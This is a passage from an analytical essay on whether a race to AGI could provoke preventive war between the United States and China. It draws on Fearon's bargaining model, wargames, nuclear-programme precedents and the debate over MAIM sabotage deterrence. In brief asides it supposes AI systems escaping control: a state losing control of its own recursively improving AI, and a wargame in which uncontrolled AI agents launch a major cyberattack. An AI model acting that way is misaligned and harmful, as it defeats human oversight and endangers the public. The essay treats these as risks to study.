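The declining state in Fearon's model need not be the weaker one. A state that alone has AGI and expects its rival to get it soon is about to lose power, and it has more power to lose than a weaker state. In the formula, with d still at 0.9 and c at 0.2, a state with a 90 per cent chance of winning attacks if it expects that chance to fall below about 87 per cent. A state with a 30 per cent chance gains nothing by attacking, even if it expects to lose everything by waiting.

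There are other reasons to worry that the leader might attack. A state that already has AGI knows how useful it is, while a follower acting before anyone has it must guess. The leader could also use AGI to plan and carry out the attack, perhaps with hacking tools that the follower cannot yet match. If AGI seemed to offer protection against nuclear retaliation, it would remove the main deterrent to such a war.

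A follower can often do better by copying than by attacking. Suppose the state whose chance of winning will fall from 60 to 50 per cent expects to catch up after one year. The rising state can offer it at most 1 this year and may leave it nothing next year, but from then on it has the same prospects as before the fall, worth 4. Waiting is therefore worth up to 1 + 0 + 0.81 × 4 = 4.24 after discounting, which is more than the 4 from attacking. If catching up takes two years, waiting is worth at most 3.92, and attacking looks slightly better.

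Chinese developers have so far stayed within months of the best public American models, so copying looks like a good strategy for Beijing. It also avoids the risk of a war that might destroy the chips and factories China needs to use what it copies. Copying could become less attractive if a new American method proved hard to steal, or if running it took far more compute than China had.

Copying gives the follower a reason to wait, but it also gives the leader a reason to attack before the follower catches up. If Washington believed that it had AGI and that Beijing would have it within six months, it would be in the position that Burdette and Demelash find most dangerous. But a strike would have to succeed against a nuclear-armed country with many data centres and thousands of capable researchers, and it might gain Washington only a few more months. Attacking seems unwise unless those months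 would be decisive.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, is more pessimistic about the overall risk. It applies Fearon's theory to superintelligence and argues that there is a significant risk of war before one state develops it, mainly because of the commitment problem. Its argument is sound if superintelligence would leave the loser at the winner's mercy. But the commitment problem alone does not make war likely, because an attack also has to work and has to harm the attacker less than submission would. These further conditions are a good reason to side with Burdette and Demelash on the probability, though a weaker one if technology makes disarming strikes less harmful to the attacker.

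### What leaders believe

All the quantities in the formula are a leader's estimates. Suppose a leader with a 60 per cent chance of winning a war thinks that a rival's AI will probably change nothing, but could leave their country with nothing. With d at 0.9 and c at 0.2, attacking is worth 4. Waiting is worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6 if nothing changes, and 1 if the worst happens. The leader therefore does better to attack if they put the chance of the worst outcome above one in six, even if they aren't convinced that AGI is coming.

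For an attack to be rational, the state considering it would have to fear a very bad outcome from the shift in power. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, starts its account of a Chinese decision to attack from the premise that China expects near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence. This means that either the Communist Party loses power entirely or China is no longer a great power. A leader who expected only slower growth and the loss of some export markets would have much less reason to attack.

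Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, observes that advisers who tell policymakers how powerful AI may become could make them more likely to attack, since the risk depends on whether policymakers believe it. Keeping them ignorant would not solve this, because a government that first learned about AGI in a crisis would have to judge the danger within days, and it might be easier to frighten than one that had thought about the subject for years.

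RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* argues that uncertainty about what AGI will do might make the pressure for preventive action especially strong, but might also discourage leaders from taking great risks while it is unclear how large or near the danger is. In the example above, a leader whose estimate lies anywhere between 5 and 40 per cent could reasonably decide either to act or to hold back.

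Nobody has had to make this decision, so researchers have used exercises to study it. For *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) ran a scenario called Two Moonshots six times, with participants advising the American president. Participants first learned that the Chinese Communist Party had approved a $200 billion programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. Later, a leading American AI company announced that it had crossed what it considered the AGI threshold and asked for government support. Participants therefore had to consider the problem first when the United States might be behind, and then when it might be ahead.

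The participants' advice depended heavily on what they thought AGI was. Those who believed it would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures, and were more willing to consider options that might help American AI but destabilise relations with China. Participants who worried most about falling behind favoured countering China's progress or speeding up America's. Those who worried more about AI's danger to humanity were prepared to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing.

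This is useful evidence that beliefs affect advice, but we can learn little from it about how often a real government would attack. In a companion report, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe the format as a two-hour discussion in two turns among 10 to 16 people, who are chosen for their careers and knowledge and need no preparation. The players in Two Moonshots did not have to live with the consequences of their advice, and they represented only the American side, so the exercise could not show how Beijing would have responded. Smith and colleagues present such games as a way to explore problems that are not yet well understood, which is a more modest aim than forecasting.

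The companion report covers four runs of another scenario, Robot Insurgency, which shows how a government could end up fighting the wrong opponent. A huge cyberattack hits the United States, and the government cannot tell who is responsible. Participants favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they suspected China, terrorists or an AI system acting on its own. About a week later in the game, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. A president who had already blamed Beijing might have acted before then, particularly if advisers had been warning for months that China was about to pull ahead.

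Another game gives some support to the more familiar fear that the side that is behind will attack. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes a board game in which teams play technology companies and governments, such as those of China and the United States. Governments that saw themselves falling behind sometimes used military action to stop the leader from deploying radically transformative AI, and the game's developers said that this concern had grown over time. Players can take more risks than real leaders because their decisions have no real consequences. Still, the result suggests that people who accept the premise of a decisive AI lead find a preventive attack easy to justify. Such an attack may be harder to carry out successfully, since disruptions to the chip supply in these games slowed AI progress without stopping it and made the situation less stable.

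## What states did when a rival neared a decisive weapon

No government has yet had to decide whether to attack a rival's AGI programme, but several have had to decide whether to attack a rival's nuclear programme. A state building its first bomb expects the weapon to make it much safer and more influential, and its rivals can often foresee this years in advance. If expected shifts in power make attack rational, nuclear programmes should have provoked attacks.

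Nuclear programmes have provoked some attacks. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 when states targeted nuclear facilities in countries without nuclear weapons. Most of these attacks happened during wars that started for other reasons. The Allies repeatedly attacked a plant in occupied Norway that made heavy water for Germany's programme, Iran and Iraq bombed each other's reactors in the 1980s, and the United States bombed Iraqi nuclear sites in 1991. In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2012), Fuhrmann and Kreps counted only two peacetime attacks, Israel's raids on Iraq in 1981 and on Syria in 2007.

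Governments have also seriously considered attacks that they did not carry out. The table gives five of Fuhrmann's examples.

| Possible attacker | Target | When | Why it did not attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | China | 1963–64 | High expected costs |
| Soviet Union | South Africa | 1970s | Washington did not agree to help |
| India | Pakistan | 1982–87 | Fear of international condemnation, among other reasons |
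| United States | North Korea | 1994 | High expected costs, then a diplomatic agreement |
| United States | Syria | 2007 | President Bush expected a severe political backlash |

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) collected the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. Both were more likely if the two states had fought before, if the target had a highly autocratic government, or if their foreign policy interests diverged. In 2020, Fox and colleagues reran the calculation with the original data and code and got the same result for past fighting, which confirms the arithmetic but not the theory behind it.

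Fuhrmann and Kreps also found that neither the prospect of retaliation nor concern about condemnation deterred attackers. This is surprising, because such consequences seem to have stopped most of the attacks in the table. One possible explanation is that their data include attacks that governments only considered. A frightened government may plan an attack whatever the likely consequences, and weigh them only when deciding whether to carry it out.

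Sobek, Foster and Robison argue that a nuclear weapons programme gives rivals time to settle their grievances by force before the bomb is ready, and their comparison of many countries supports this. *Unfair fights* finds that preventive conflict is most likely when a dominant power faces a weak but rising state, and that a rising state approaching equality is less dangerous than theorists have long believed. These findings fit Burdette and Demelash's conclusion that the leader in AI is more likely to attack than the follower. They are also mildly reassuring about the United States and China, because China is not a weak state by any conventional measure.

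### The American monopoly, 1945–49

From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, and its leaders knew that the Soviet Union would eventually build them too. Some people wanted to use the monopoly while it lasted. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime atomic bomb programme, argued in 1946 that a ruthlessly realistic America would destroy any potential enemy's ability to make atomic weapons before that enemy could threaten anyone. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted the West to threaten Moscow with war if it refused to accept international control of atomic energy.

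President Truman's government did not attack the Soviet Union to stop it from getting an atomic bomb, partly because it could not count on a quick victory. The United States had 13 bombs in 1947 and about 50 in 1948. In May 1949 a committee of American officers estimated that a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent, but would not by itself force a surrender. Meanwhile, the Soviet army might have overrun Western Europe. Many officials also thought a surprise attack would be immoral, and Truman publicly rejected preventive war in 1950.

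The American government also thought it had more time. In the summer of 1949 the CIA considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a first Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one that August. American leaders did not know how close the Soviet Union was, so the monopoly years don't show that leaders will hold back when they know a rival is close to a decisive weapon.

### China's programme, 1963–64

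The American debate about China is a better test, because officials believed a Chinese bomb was at most a few years away. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) reconstructs the debate from declassified documents. President Kennedy feared that a Chinese nuclear test would be the worst event of the 1960s. According to one official, Kennedy wondered aloud about sending an unmarked aircraft to destroy China's few nuclear plants.

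In April 1963 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff sent the Pentagon a long list of ways to make China sign a treaty banning nuclear tests. The options ranged from propaganda and sabotage to a blockade, air strikes and a tactical nuclear weapon. In their covering memo, the Chiefs called the open use of force unrealistic, because China might retaliate and might later break any treaty it had signed under duress. They thought Soviet cooperation might determine whether the result was escalation or quick Chinese compliance.

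Kennedy tried to get that cooperation. In July his envoy Averell Harriman raised the subject in Moscow, but the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was not interested and predicted that nuclear weapons would make China more restrained. In September Kennedy discussed a commando raid with Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, and asked whether the Chinese would shoot down the planes before 300 to 500 men could reach a site as remote as Baotou. By December the Joint Chiefs had a plan to bomb China's nuclear plants with conventional weapons, but it needed so many flights that they suggested studying a nuclear attack on the same plants.

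Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department, did much to weaken the case for an attack. In October 1963 he argued that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power in Asia. He thought Chinese leaders would probably stay cautious because the United States could hit their country and they could not hit the United States. If he was right, the shift in power that Kennedy wanted to prevent was small.

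In April 1964 Johnson warned that the United States might not know where all the important plants were. He thought even a successful attack would gain perhaps four or five years, after which China would probably rebuild underground with better air defences. China might also retaliate against Taiwan or American bases, and much of the world would blame Washington. Johnson concluded that the threat did not justify these risks and drawbacks, and preferred to keep even covert action in reserve in case of open Chinese aggression.

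President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers reached a similar decision on 15 September 1964. They preferred to let China's nuclear test go ahead rather than launch an unprovoked attack without allies, and Johnson agreed that day. They still hoped for joint action with Moscow, but ten days later the Soviet ambassador made clear that he took a Chinese bomb for granted. The approaching presidential election also discouraged a confrontation, according to a summary of Burr and Richelson's article. It is hard to say how much the election mattered, since Johnson had other good reasons not to attack.

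American intelligence was wrong about much of China's nuclear programme. Analysts assumed that the first bomb would use plutonium, and they mistook a plant at Baotou for a plutonium reactor. The bomb used uranium enriched at Lanzhou, where they thought work was behind schedule, so even a flawless commando raid on Baotou would have left the enrichment plant untouched. Lanzhou had produced suitable uranium by January 1964. At the end of August, the analysts still expected no test before 1965, but China exploded its bomb on 16 October.

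### Osirak and the effect of attacks

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied reactor near Baghdad. Iraq had fought Israel in 1948 and 1973. Its nuclear programme depended heavily on Osirak. Prime Minister Menachem Begin said afterwards that Saddam Hussein would otherwise have built several bombs and caused another Holocaust. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian, and did not lead to a wider war.

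The raid on Osirak may have made Iraq more determined to get nuclear weapons. The reactor was officially civilian and under international inspection, so Iraq would have found it hard to use for weapons unnoticed. Research published by the Belfer Center concludes that the attack triggered a far more focused weapons effort, which was close to success when the 1991 war interrupted it. After the raid, Iraq turned to enriching uranium at secret sites. American bombers missed some of its facilities in 1991 because nobody in Washington knew they existed.

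Destroying a plant can bring a bomb closer if the government responds by working harder to build one. Suppose a programme needs 12 more years at its present level of effort. An attack destroys three years' worth of work, so it now needs 15. If the government then doubles the effort, it will finish in seven and a half years instead of the original 12.

Supporters of the raid reply that Iraq might have had plutonium as well as uranium by 1991 if Osirak had survived. Dick Cheney, the American defence secretary during the 1991 war, thanked the Israeli pilots for making that war easier. France also refused to help Iraq's nuclear programme after the raid, which cut off an important source of technology. There is strong evidence that Iraq tried harder to build a bomb after 1981. The evidence that the raid alone was responsible is weaker, because Iraq's war with Iran gave Saddam another reason to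 want a bomb and we can't know what he would have done without the attack.

Fuhrmann and Kreps also examined 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007 to see whether they delayed the target's programme. The peacetime attacks caused only modest delays. Wartime attacks were less successful, because bombs often missed or the attackers did not know where the important sites were. The successful attacks came well before the target was close to a bomb, which is when international law offers the least justification for attacking.

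### The attacks on Iran

In a 2012 article, Fuhrmann and Kreps doubted that Israel or the United States would attack Iran's nuclear programme, and thought an attack would probably fail. Iran had spread its facilities over many sites, might have other, undiscovered ones, and had enough experts to rebuild quickly. Israel and Iran had also never fought a direct war, and past fighting was one of the best predictors of an attack.

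That changed in 2024, when Iran twice fired large numbers of missiles at Israel and Israel struck back. On 13 June 2025 Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites and killing nuclear scientists and military commanders. On 22 June American aircraft and missiles hit the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and the nuclear complex at Isfahan. Past fighting again predicted an attack, but doubts about whether an attack would work did not prevent one.

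American officials disagreed about how long Iran had been delayed. In an early assessment, the Defense Intelligence Agency estimated a few months. The director of the CIA said Iran would need years to rebuild several key facilities, and in July the Pentagon estimated a delay of one to two years. These estimates differ partly because rebuilding an enrichment industry takes much longer than making a few bombs from material already enriched.

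Before the attacks, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency. That would be enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. After the attacks, Iran suspended cooperation with the agency, and inspectors could no longer verify where the uranium was. The bombing destroyed much of Iran's equipment, but afterwards its enemies knew less about what remained. In Debs and Monteiro's theory, such uncertainty makes another attack more likely.

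The Pentagon thought the first strikes on Iran had set its nuclear programme back by one to two years, but the United States and Israel were at war with Iran again in February 2026, well before that time had passed. Such attacks may be getting more common. Horschig, in *Turning a Blind Eye*, finds an overall upward trend in preventive attacks on nuclear programmes between 1942 and 2023, before the two campaigns against Iran.

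### The Soviet war scare

In the early 1980s the Soviet Union feared that it was falling dangerously far behind the United States, but it did not attack. The best evidence about how it measured the gap is *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, declassified in 2015. The review describes VRYAN, a computer model that the KGB began using in 1979 to warn of a surprise nuclear attack.

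VRYAN compared the total economic, military and political power of the two countries using 40,000 weighted pieces of data, and about 200 KGB employees kept it up to date. It gave the United States a fixed score of 100. The KGB considered the Soviet Union safe from a first strike at 60, comfortably safe at 70, and dangerously inferior below 40. Some KGB officers had expected technological progress to improve the Soviet score, but by 1984 it had fallen to 45.

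If the score dropped below 40, the KGB and military leaders were to tell the political leadership that they could no longer guarantee the country's security. The review also mentions a claim that the Soviet Union would then attack within a few weeks. It calls such an attack preemptive, but an attack triggered only by a low score would have been preventive. The Board found no evidence that Soviet leaders made contingency plans based on the model, which apparently had no link to military operations.

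The Soviet armed forces did prepare for an American attack. Missile submarines on duty needed up to four hours to launch before 1980, but only 20 minutes by the middle of the decade. In November 1983, when NATO practised releasing nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, the Soviet Union put its air forces in East Germany and Poland on heightened alert. The American officers in charge did not respond. The Board thought this was the right decision, but said they had made it on instinct because nobody had told them how Soviet thinking had changed.

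American intelligence agencies concluded in 1984 that Soviet talk of war was propaganda. The Board rejected this view, and the CIA's *A Cold War Conundrum* (1997) also concluded that the scare was real. The Board's case that the Soviets were afraid is persuasive, because they changed their secret military routines as well as their public statements. Its case is less conclusive about how close anyone came to war, and the Board itself called its account a plausible interpretation of incomplete evidence.

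Even after a surprise American attack, the Soviet Union could still have devastated the United States. The Board estimated that VRYAN would have shown Soviet forces delivering only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads their war plans required, but that is still around 1,500 warheads, far more than enough. Soviet planners could therefore feel badly exposed even though American leaders had strong reason not to attack.

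VRYAN's results also depended on what the KGB chose to count, which was reportedly the factors that Soviet experts thought had decided the Second World War. Today, a similar index would give China about 14 points to America's 100 if it counted only AI compute, and nearly 900 if it counted only new industrial robots. A government that relied on a single score could become more or less alarmed just by changing the weights.

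### How far the nuclear record applies to AI

Governments are likely to misjudge secret AI programmes at least as badly as they misjudged nuclear ones. In 1964 American analysts could photograph China's plants but couldn't tell what some of them did, and satellite images of data centres have the same limitation. The expected shift in power may be even harder to estimate, because officials today don't agree about what AGI is. American officials in 1964 knew what a nuclear explosion could do and still disagreed about how much a Chinese bomb would change.

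Companies own most AI data centres, while governments usually own the plants that make material for bombs. Civilian status has not always protected nuclear facilities. Iraq repeatedly bombed Iran's unfinished power station at Bushehr, and Iraq's own Osirak reactor, which was also bombed, was officially civilian. But neither site provided a service that people in other countries relied on every day. Destroying a large data centre could disrupt businesses around the world, including some in the attacker's own country.

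AI programmes can also recover from an attack faster than nuclear ones. Iraq and Syria each depended on one main site when Israel attacked them, and a reactor takes years to rebuild. An AI company can move its work to other data centres, although replacing large numbers of advanced chips would take longer. But even a short delay could matter in AI. Robert Johnson thought a delay of four or five years was too little to justify attacking China, while a close race to AGI could be decided by six months.

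The most important difference is that the United States and China both have nuclear weapons. The closest precedent is from 1969, when the Soviet Union considered attacking China's nuclear facilities during a border conflict, five years after the first Chinese nuclear test. A Soviet diplomat asked an American official how the United States would react to an attack. The Soviet Union did not attack, although China's arsenal was tiny compared with today's. The 2010 study by Fuhrmann and Kreps covers only targets without nuclear weapons, so its finding that retaliation does not deter attackers is weak evidence about a strike on American or Chinese AI.

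## Threatening to disable a rival's AI programme, and ways to avert attack

In 1969 the Soviet Union considered attacking the nuclear facilities of China, which already had nuclear weapons, but held back. The United States and China might one day face a similar decision about each other's AI programmes. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the prospect of such attacks could keep the peace, because a state that expects its rivals to wreck its bid for AI dominance has less reason to make one. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They called the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

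### What MAIM threatens

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang claim that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers. They argue that no major power would let a rival turn a lead in AI into permanent dominance, and that a large AI project is fairly easy to sabotage.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, defend the proposal against its critics. They think a state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists could invent new weapons faster than anyone could respond, perhaps including some that defeat nuclear deterrence. Rivals could not rely on its promise never to use them. The most likely route to sole access is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. A state that started one might turn a lead of a few months into one that nobody could close. It might also lose control of its own AI, which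 would worry even its allies.

The threatened responses escalate from spying and covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres, and finally wider hostilities that could hit targets unrelated to AI. A state that starts with milder measures gives its rival a chance to stop. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), points out that the state also learns whether those measures are enough. MIRI wants to prevent the development of superintelligence.

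Sabotage without rules would be very dangerous, so Hendrycks and Khoja recommend ways to make the arrangement stable. Governments should explain what they would do at each stage and tie sabotage to specific threats to their security. They should keep discussing which kinds of AI development they would not tolerate, and avoid protecting their data centres so heavily that rivals see the work as a drastic escalation. Over time, inspections should replace some spying.

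Hendrycks and Khoja call such sabotage preemption, but unless the project is about to produce an attack, sabotaging it is prevention, which international law usually forbids. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these words better describe the bid for dominance, which they think a rival could treat as an act of war. But the same computers can design medicines or weapons, so a government that starts a large AI project will rarely describe it as a bid for dominance, or even think of it as one.

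In Schelling's terms, MAIM is partly compellence. Most of the leading AI companies already plan to automate their own research, so a rival would often be trying to stop something under way. It would have to keep escalating until the other side gave in, which is harder than ordinary deterrence.

The claim that MAIM already describes the world is doubtful. MIRI asks why, apart from export controls, there have not already been threats or sabotage to stop AI progress. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who study AI policy, doubt that states have the foresight to act so early. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence agencies need little reason to spy on a rival's AI, and that military hackers prepare attacks on rivals' technology even when the stakes are low. Their account is plausible, but secret preparations do not deter a rival that does not know about them.

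### How it differs from nuclear retaliation

A nuclear-armed state deters an attack by threatening to punish the attacker afterwards. Under MAIM, a state threatens to stop a rival's AI project before it is finished, which is mainly deterrence by denial.

| | Nuclear retaliation | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| When the state acts | After it has suffered an attack | Before its rival finishes the project |
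| What the rival stands to lose | Its cities | Its project, or some years of progress |
| What the state must be able to do | Hit back with weapons that survived | Find the project and disrupt it |
| Whether the state must identify an attacker | Yes | No |
| How long it has to work | Indefinitely | Until states agree on something better |

Wildeford and Delaney object that retaliation would be less reliable under MAIM than it is with nuclear weapons, and that a victim might not know who had sabotaged its project. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM requires neither reliable retaliation nor a known culprit, because the risk of sabotage can discourage a project even if no one can trace the saboteur. This is a good defence of the threat itself, but a government that had just lost a project worth billions of dollars might well want revenge, and might blame the wrong state if several could have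 done it.

MAIM also threatens much less than nuclear weapons do. Rehman and colleagues point out that a state loses about as much by halting its own programme as by having a rival destroy it, so it may as well carry on and hope. Suppose superintelligence would be worth 100 to a state, the attempt would cost it 20, and halting is worth 0. If s is the chance that rivals stop the project, the attempt is worth

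100 × (1 − s) − 20.

The state is deterred only if s is above 80 per cent. If superintelligence would be worth 1,000, s has to be above 98 per cent.

A reward for holding back makes deterrence easier. If the state expects to gain 15 by halting, perhaps because its rivals would halt too, the chance of successful sabotage needed to deter it falls from 80 to 65 per cent. If the prize is 1,000, that chance falls only from 98 to 96.5 per cent. A leader who thinks superintelligence would decide everything has the strongest motive to sabotage a rival's project, but is also the hardest to deter from starting their own. MIRI reaches the same conclusion without the arithmetic, and doubts that delay alone would deter a state that believed its survival was at stake.

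Hendrycks and Khoja reply that their proposals would help even if a state raced ahead regardless. That state would have to spend money on protection instead of research. If its rivals made their strongest threats against the riskiest methods, it might choose safer ones. If it refused all talks, its rivals would learn something about its intentions. These benefits are real, but they come from slowing a race and making it somewhat safer, and they do not show that the threat would prevent one.

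### Seeing the project and drawing the line

MIRI lists seven conditions for successful deterrence. Three concern the red line, the point at which the deterring state will respond. The rival must be unable to do the forbidden thing without crossing the line, and the deterring state must be able to see when the rival crosses it and to explain where it is. The deterring state must also be able and willing to carry out its threat, the threatened loss must outweigh the rival's gain, and the rival must respond to incentives.

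Outsiders can see large data centres but not what the chips inside are doing, and the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold has warned that this makes MAIM unstable. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a rival is running a recursion, and that intelligence analysts detect a real one 90 per cent of the time but raise a false alarm 10 per cent of the time when there is none. If they raise the alarm, the chance that the recursion is real is 0.045 ÷ (0.045 + 0.095), or about 32 per cent. A government that acted on every alarm would attack a project that was not running a recursion about two times in three.

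Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility raises the risk of conflict, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They also expect the threat of sabotage to give states a reason to accept inspections. MIRI objects that this is circular, because a state must be able to see whether a rival has crossed a red line before it can threaten to enforce it, and it would get inspections only after the threat had worked. A state could avoid this problem by threatening something unrelated to dangerous AI projects, but that would be closer to blackmail.

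Hendrycks and Khoja could answer that ordinary spying is good enough to start with and that inspections would improve it. This seems right for very large projects but is less convincing for a new research method, which might need no new buildings. They are also right that a race would be dangerous without MAIM, but misreading the signs of a recursion becomes more harmful under a doctrine that requires governments to act on them.

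Hendrycks and Khoja propose the recursion as a red line. They think sabotage would clearly be justified if a rival state had a huge fleet of AI systems designing the next generation without human help. MIRI replies that AI companies approach this point gradually, as each new model does a little more of the research, so rivals may never be able to say that a company has crossed the line.

A simple calculation shows why a gradual approach is a problem. Suppose AI does its share of the research almost instantly, so that progress depends on how long people take to do the rest. Research then goes twice as fast when AI does half the work, 10 times as fast at 90 per cent and 100 times as fast at 99 per cent. The change from 90 to 99 per cent might look routine from outside, but it would multiply the speed of research by 10, as much as all the earlier automation did. Real research would speed up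 less, because experiments take time and chips are limited.

The speed of a recursion matters too. MIRI notes that some people expect a recursion to happen too fast for rivals to notice and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put the time from a recursion to superintelligence at months to years. If a government needs three months to detect a recursion, decide what to do and act, it has time to stop one that takes a year but not one that takes six weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that if a red line at recursion turned out to be too late, states could use the same inspections to enforce an earlier one.

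They also argue that deterrence does not need a precise line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. This is a fair point about power grids, because everyone would notice the attack and know it was hostile. But an AI company that trains a better programming model may not intend to threaten anyone, so it is more likely to cross a vague line by accident.

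MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of compute in large data centres. Governments could see these more easily and would have more time to respond. But they would also lose many benefits of advanced AI and have to give up projects that are far from dangerous. A government might also doubt that a rival would risk war over a chip factory.

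### What would survive an attack

Researchers keep their knowledge when a data centre is disabled. MIRI argues in an essay that sabotage would usually delay AI development without preventing it, because developers can go back to an earlier copy of a damaged model and most states have computers at many sites. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 per cent of those it could have reached. The essay also draws on tabletop exercises in which the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI, and both slowed down but kept going. MIRI acknowledges that the sample of games is small.

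The forum post *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* uses a computer model to estimate how much later each country would reach superintelligence if it lost much of its compute. In the model, even very extensive attacks delayed superintelligence by roughly one to five years, and an attack in the last year before superintelligence never delayed it by more than three. This is mainly because compute is growing so fast that new chips soon replace the lost ones, while better algorithms reduce the number needed. The model assumes that the damaged country keeps building at any price. If investors lost confidence, the real delay could be longer.

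A government can also make up for losses by concentrating the chips it has left. Suppose a country's leading laboratory uses 20 of the country's 100 units of compute, and an attack destroys 60. If the government gives the laboratory nine-tenths of the remaining 40, the laboratory has 36 units, up from 20. In the post's model, this removes much of the delay caused by an attack, and after a mild attack it can leave the laboratory better off than before.

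Hendrycks and Khoja can accept most of this, because they see MAIM as a way to delay superintelligence for some years until states have a more stable arrangement. *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* doubts that states could use those years well. A country that has just lost its data centres is likely to move its remaining work to protected military sites and to care less about safety than about defending itself. If it eventually built superintelligence, it would also have more reason to use it against the attacker.

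Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison is not reassuring, because a second war began within nine months of the 2025 attacks on Iran. Delaying a rival's programme is useful only if something better is ready to replace the threat of attack before the delay ends.

### The risk of escalation

If sabotage only delays a project, a state that wants to stop it has to keep escalating. MIRI argues that a threat strong enough to deter would probably have to include wider attacks, which would shift the strategy from denial to punishment and make a general war more likely. If the United States and China made such attacks on each other, each would be attacking a country with nuclear weapons. Each might also doubt that the other would carry out its threat, and test it.

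Hendrycks and Khoja answer that critics are blaming MAIM for dangers that come from superintelligence. A country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it had no hope of sabotaging its rivals' projects or stealing their models. They argue that an agreed escalation ladder would give frightened governments options short of war and reduce the chance that one side mistook a limited act of sabotage for the start of a larger attack.

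This reply is strongest if governments are going to sabotage each other anyway. If they are not, the doctrine may encourage agencies to build capabilities and plans they would otherwise lack. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, from the University of Pennsylvania's global policy centre, gives a reason to think they might not. It argues that AGI would face many of the same obstacles that make decisive victory so hard in wars between great powers today. Policymakers who agreed would have little reason to develop AGI in great haste or secrecy, start a preventive war over it, or rely on MAIM.

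The case for MAIM therefore depends on a fairly narrow set of beliefs. Leaders have to believe superintelligence is dangerous enough to justify sabotage, but not so valuable that they will race for it whatever the risk. They also have to expect it to arrive slowly enough for a rival to notice beforehand.

### The advice to rehearse an intervention

In an August 2026 report, CNAS advised Washington to run an exercise testing when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. Jacob Stokes, who wrote the report, worked on national security in the Obama administration. He considered what the United States might do if China made a surprise breakthrough, for example in robotics, and was about to overtake it. The options included diplomacy, spying, cyberattacks and military strikes on data centres, possibly before China had AGI.

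Stokes treated these options differently. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes a passage suggesting that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. Stokes also noted that ordinary bombs could destroy data centres. But the report described strikes as the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war, according to *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager* on the French site Developpez.com.

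Some headlines went further than the report. WinFuture's *Irrer Vorschlag* (2026), from the German technology press, reports what it calls an insane proposal for the United States to bomb China's AGI data centres. None of the nine recommendations in CNAS's published summary proposes bombing anything. One calls for the exercise, another for diplomatic channels with China covering AGI, and a third for preparations to reverse-engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first. The headline of Wilkins's article, which says Stokes wants to "consider" strikes, is more accurate.

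At an online event on 3 September, Stokes said that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and others should begin working out what intelligence they would need to justify the proposed actions. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight in Washington, called it the height of recklessness to strike data centres because of how China might use them in future.

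Chinese state media compared armed attacks on civilian infrastructure to terrorism, according to WinFuture. 华侨网's *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), from a Chinese-language news site in Canada, conceded that a think-tank report is not an American government decision, but objected that openly discussing strikes still poisons the atmosphere and that technological competition is no reason to declare war. 看看新闻's *人工智能专家：妄言攻击中国数据中心因为美国急了* (2026), from the Shanghai outlet Kankan News, reported the reaction of Peng Jiahao, an AI researcher in the city, and its headline attributed the idea to American anxiety.

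These articles show how the idea was received in public, but little about what Chinese military planners think. Hendrycks and Khoja might welcome an open debate, since they want states to discuss what they would not tolerate. But Stokes was not speaking for the government, and so could not tell Beijing which projects would bring an attack or promise that others would be safe. A Chinese planner could therefore see the report as a reason to hide and protect data centres, but not to slow down.

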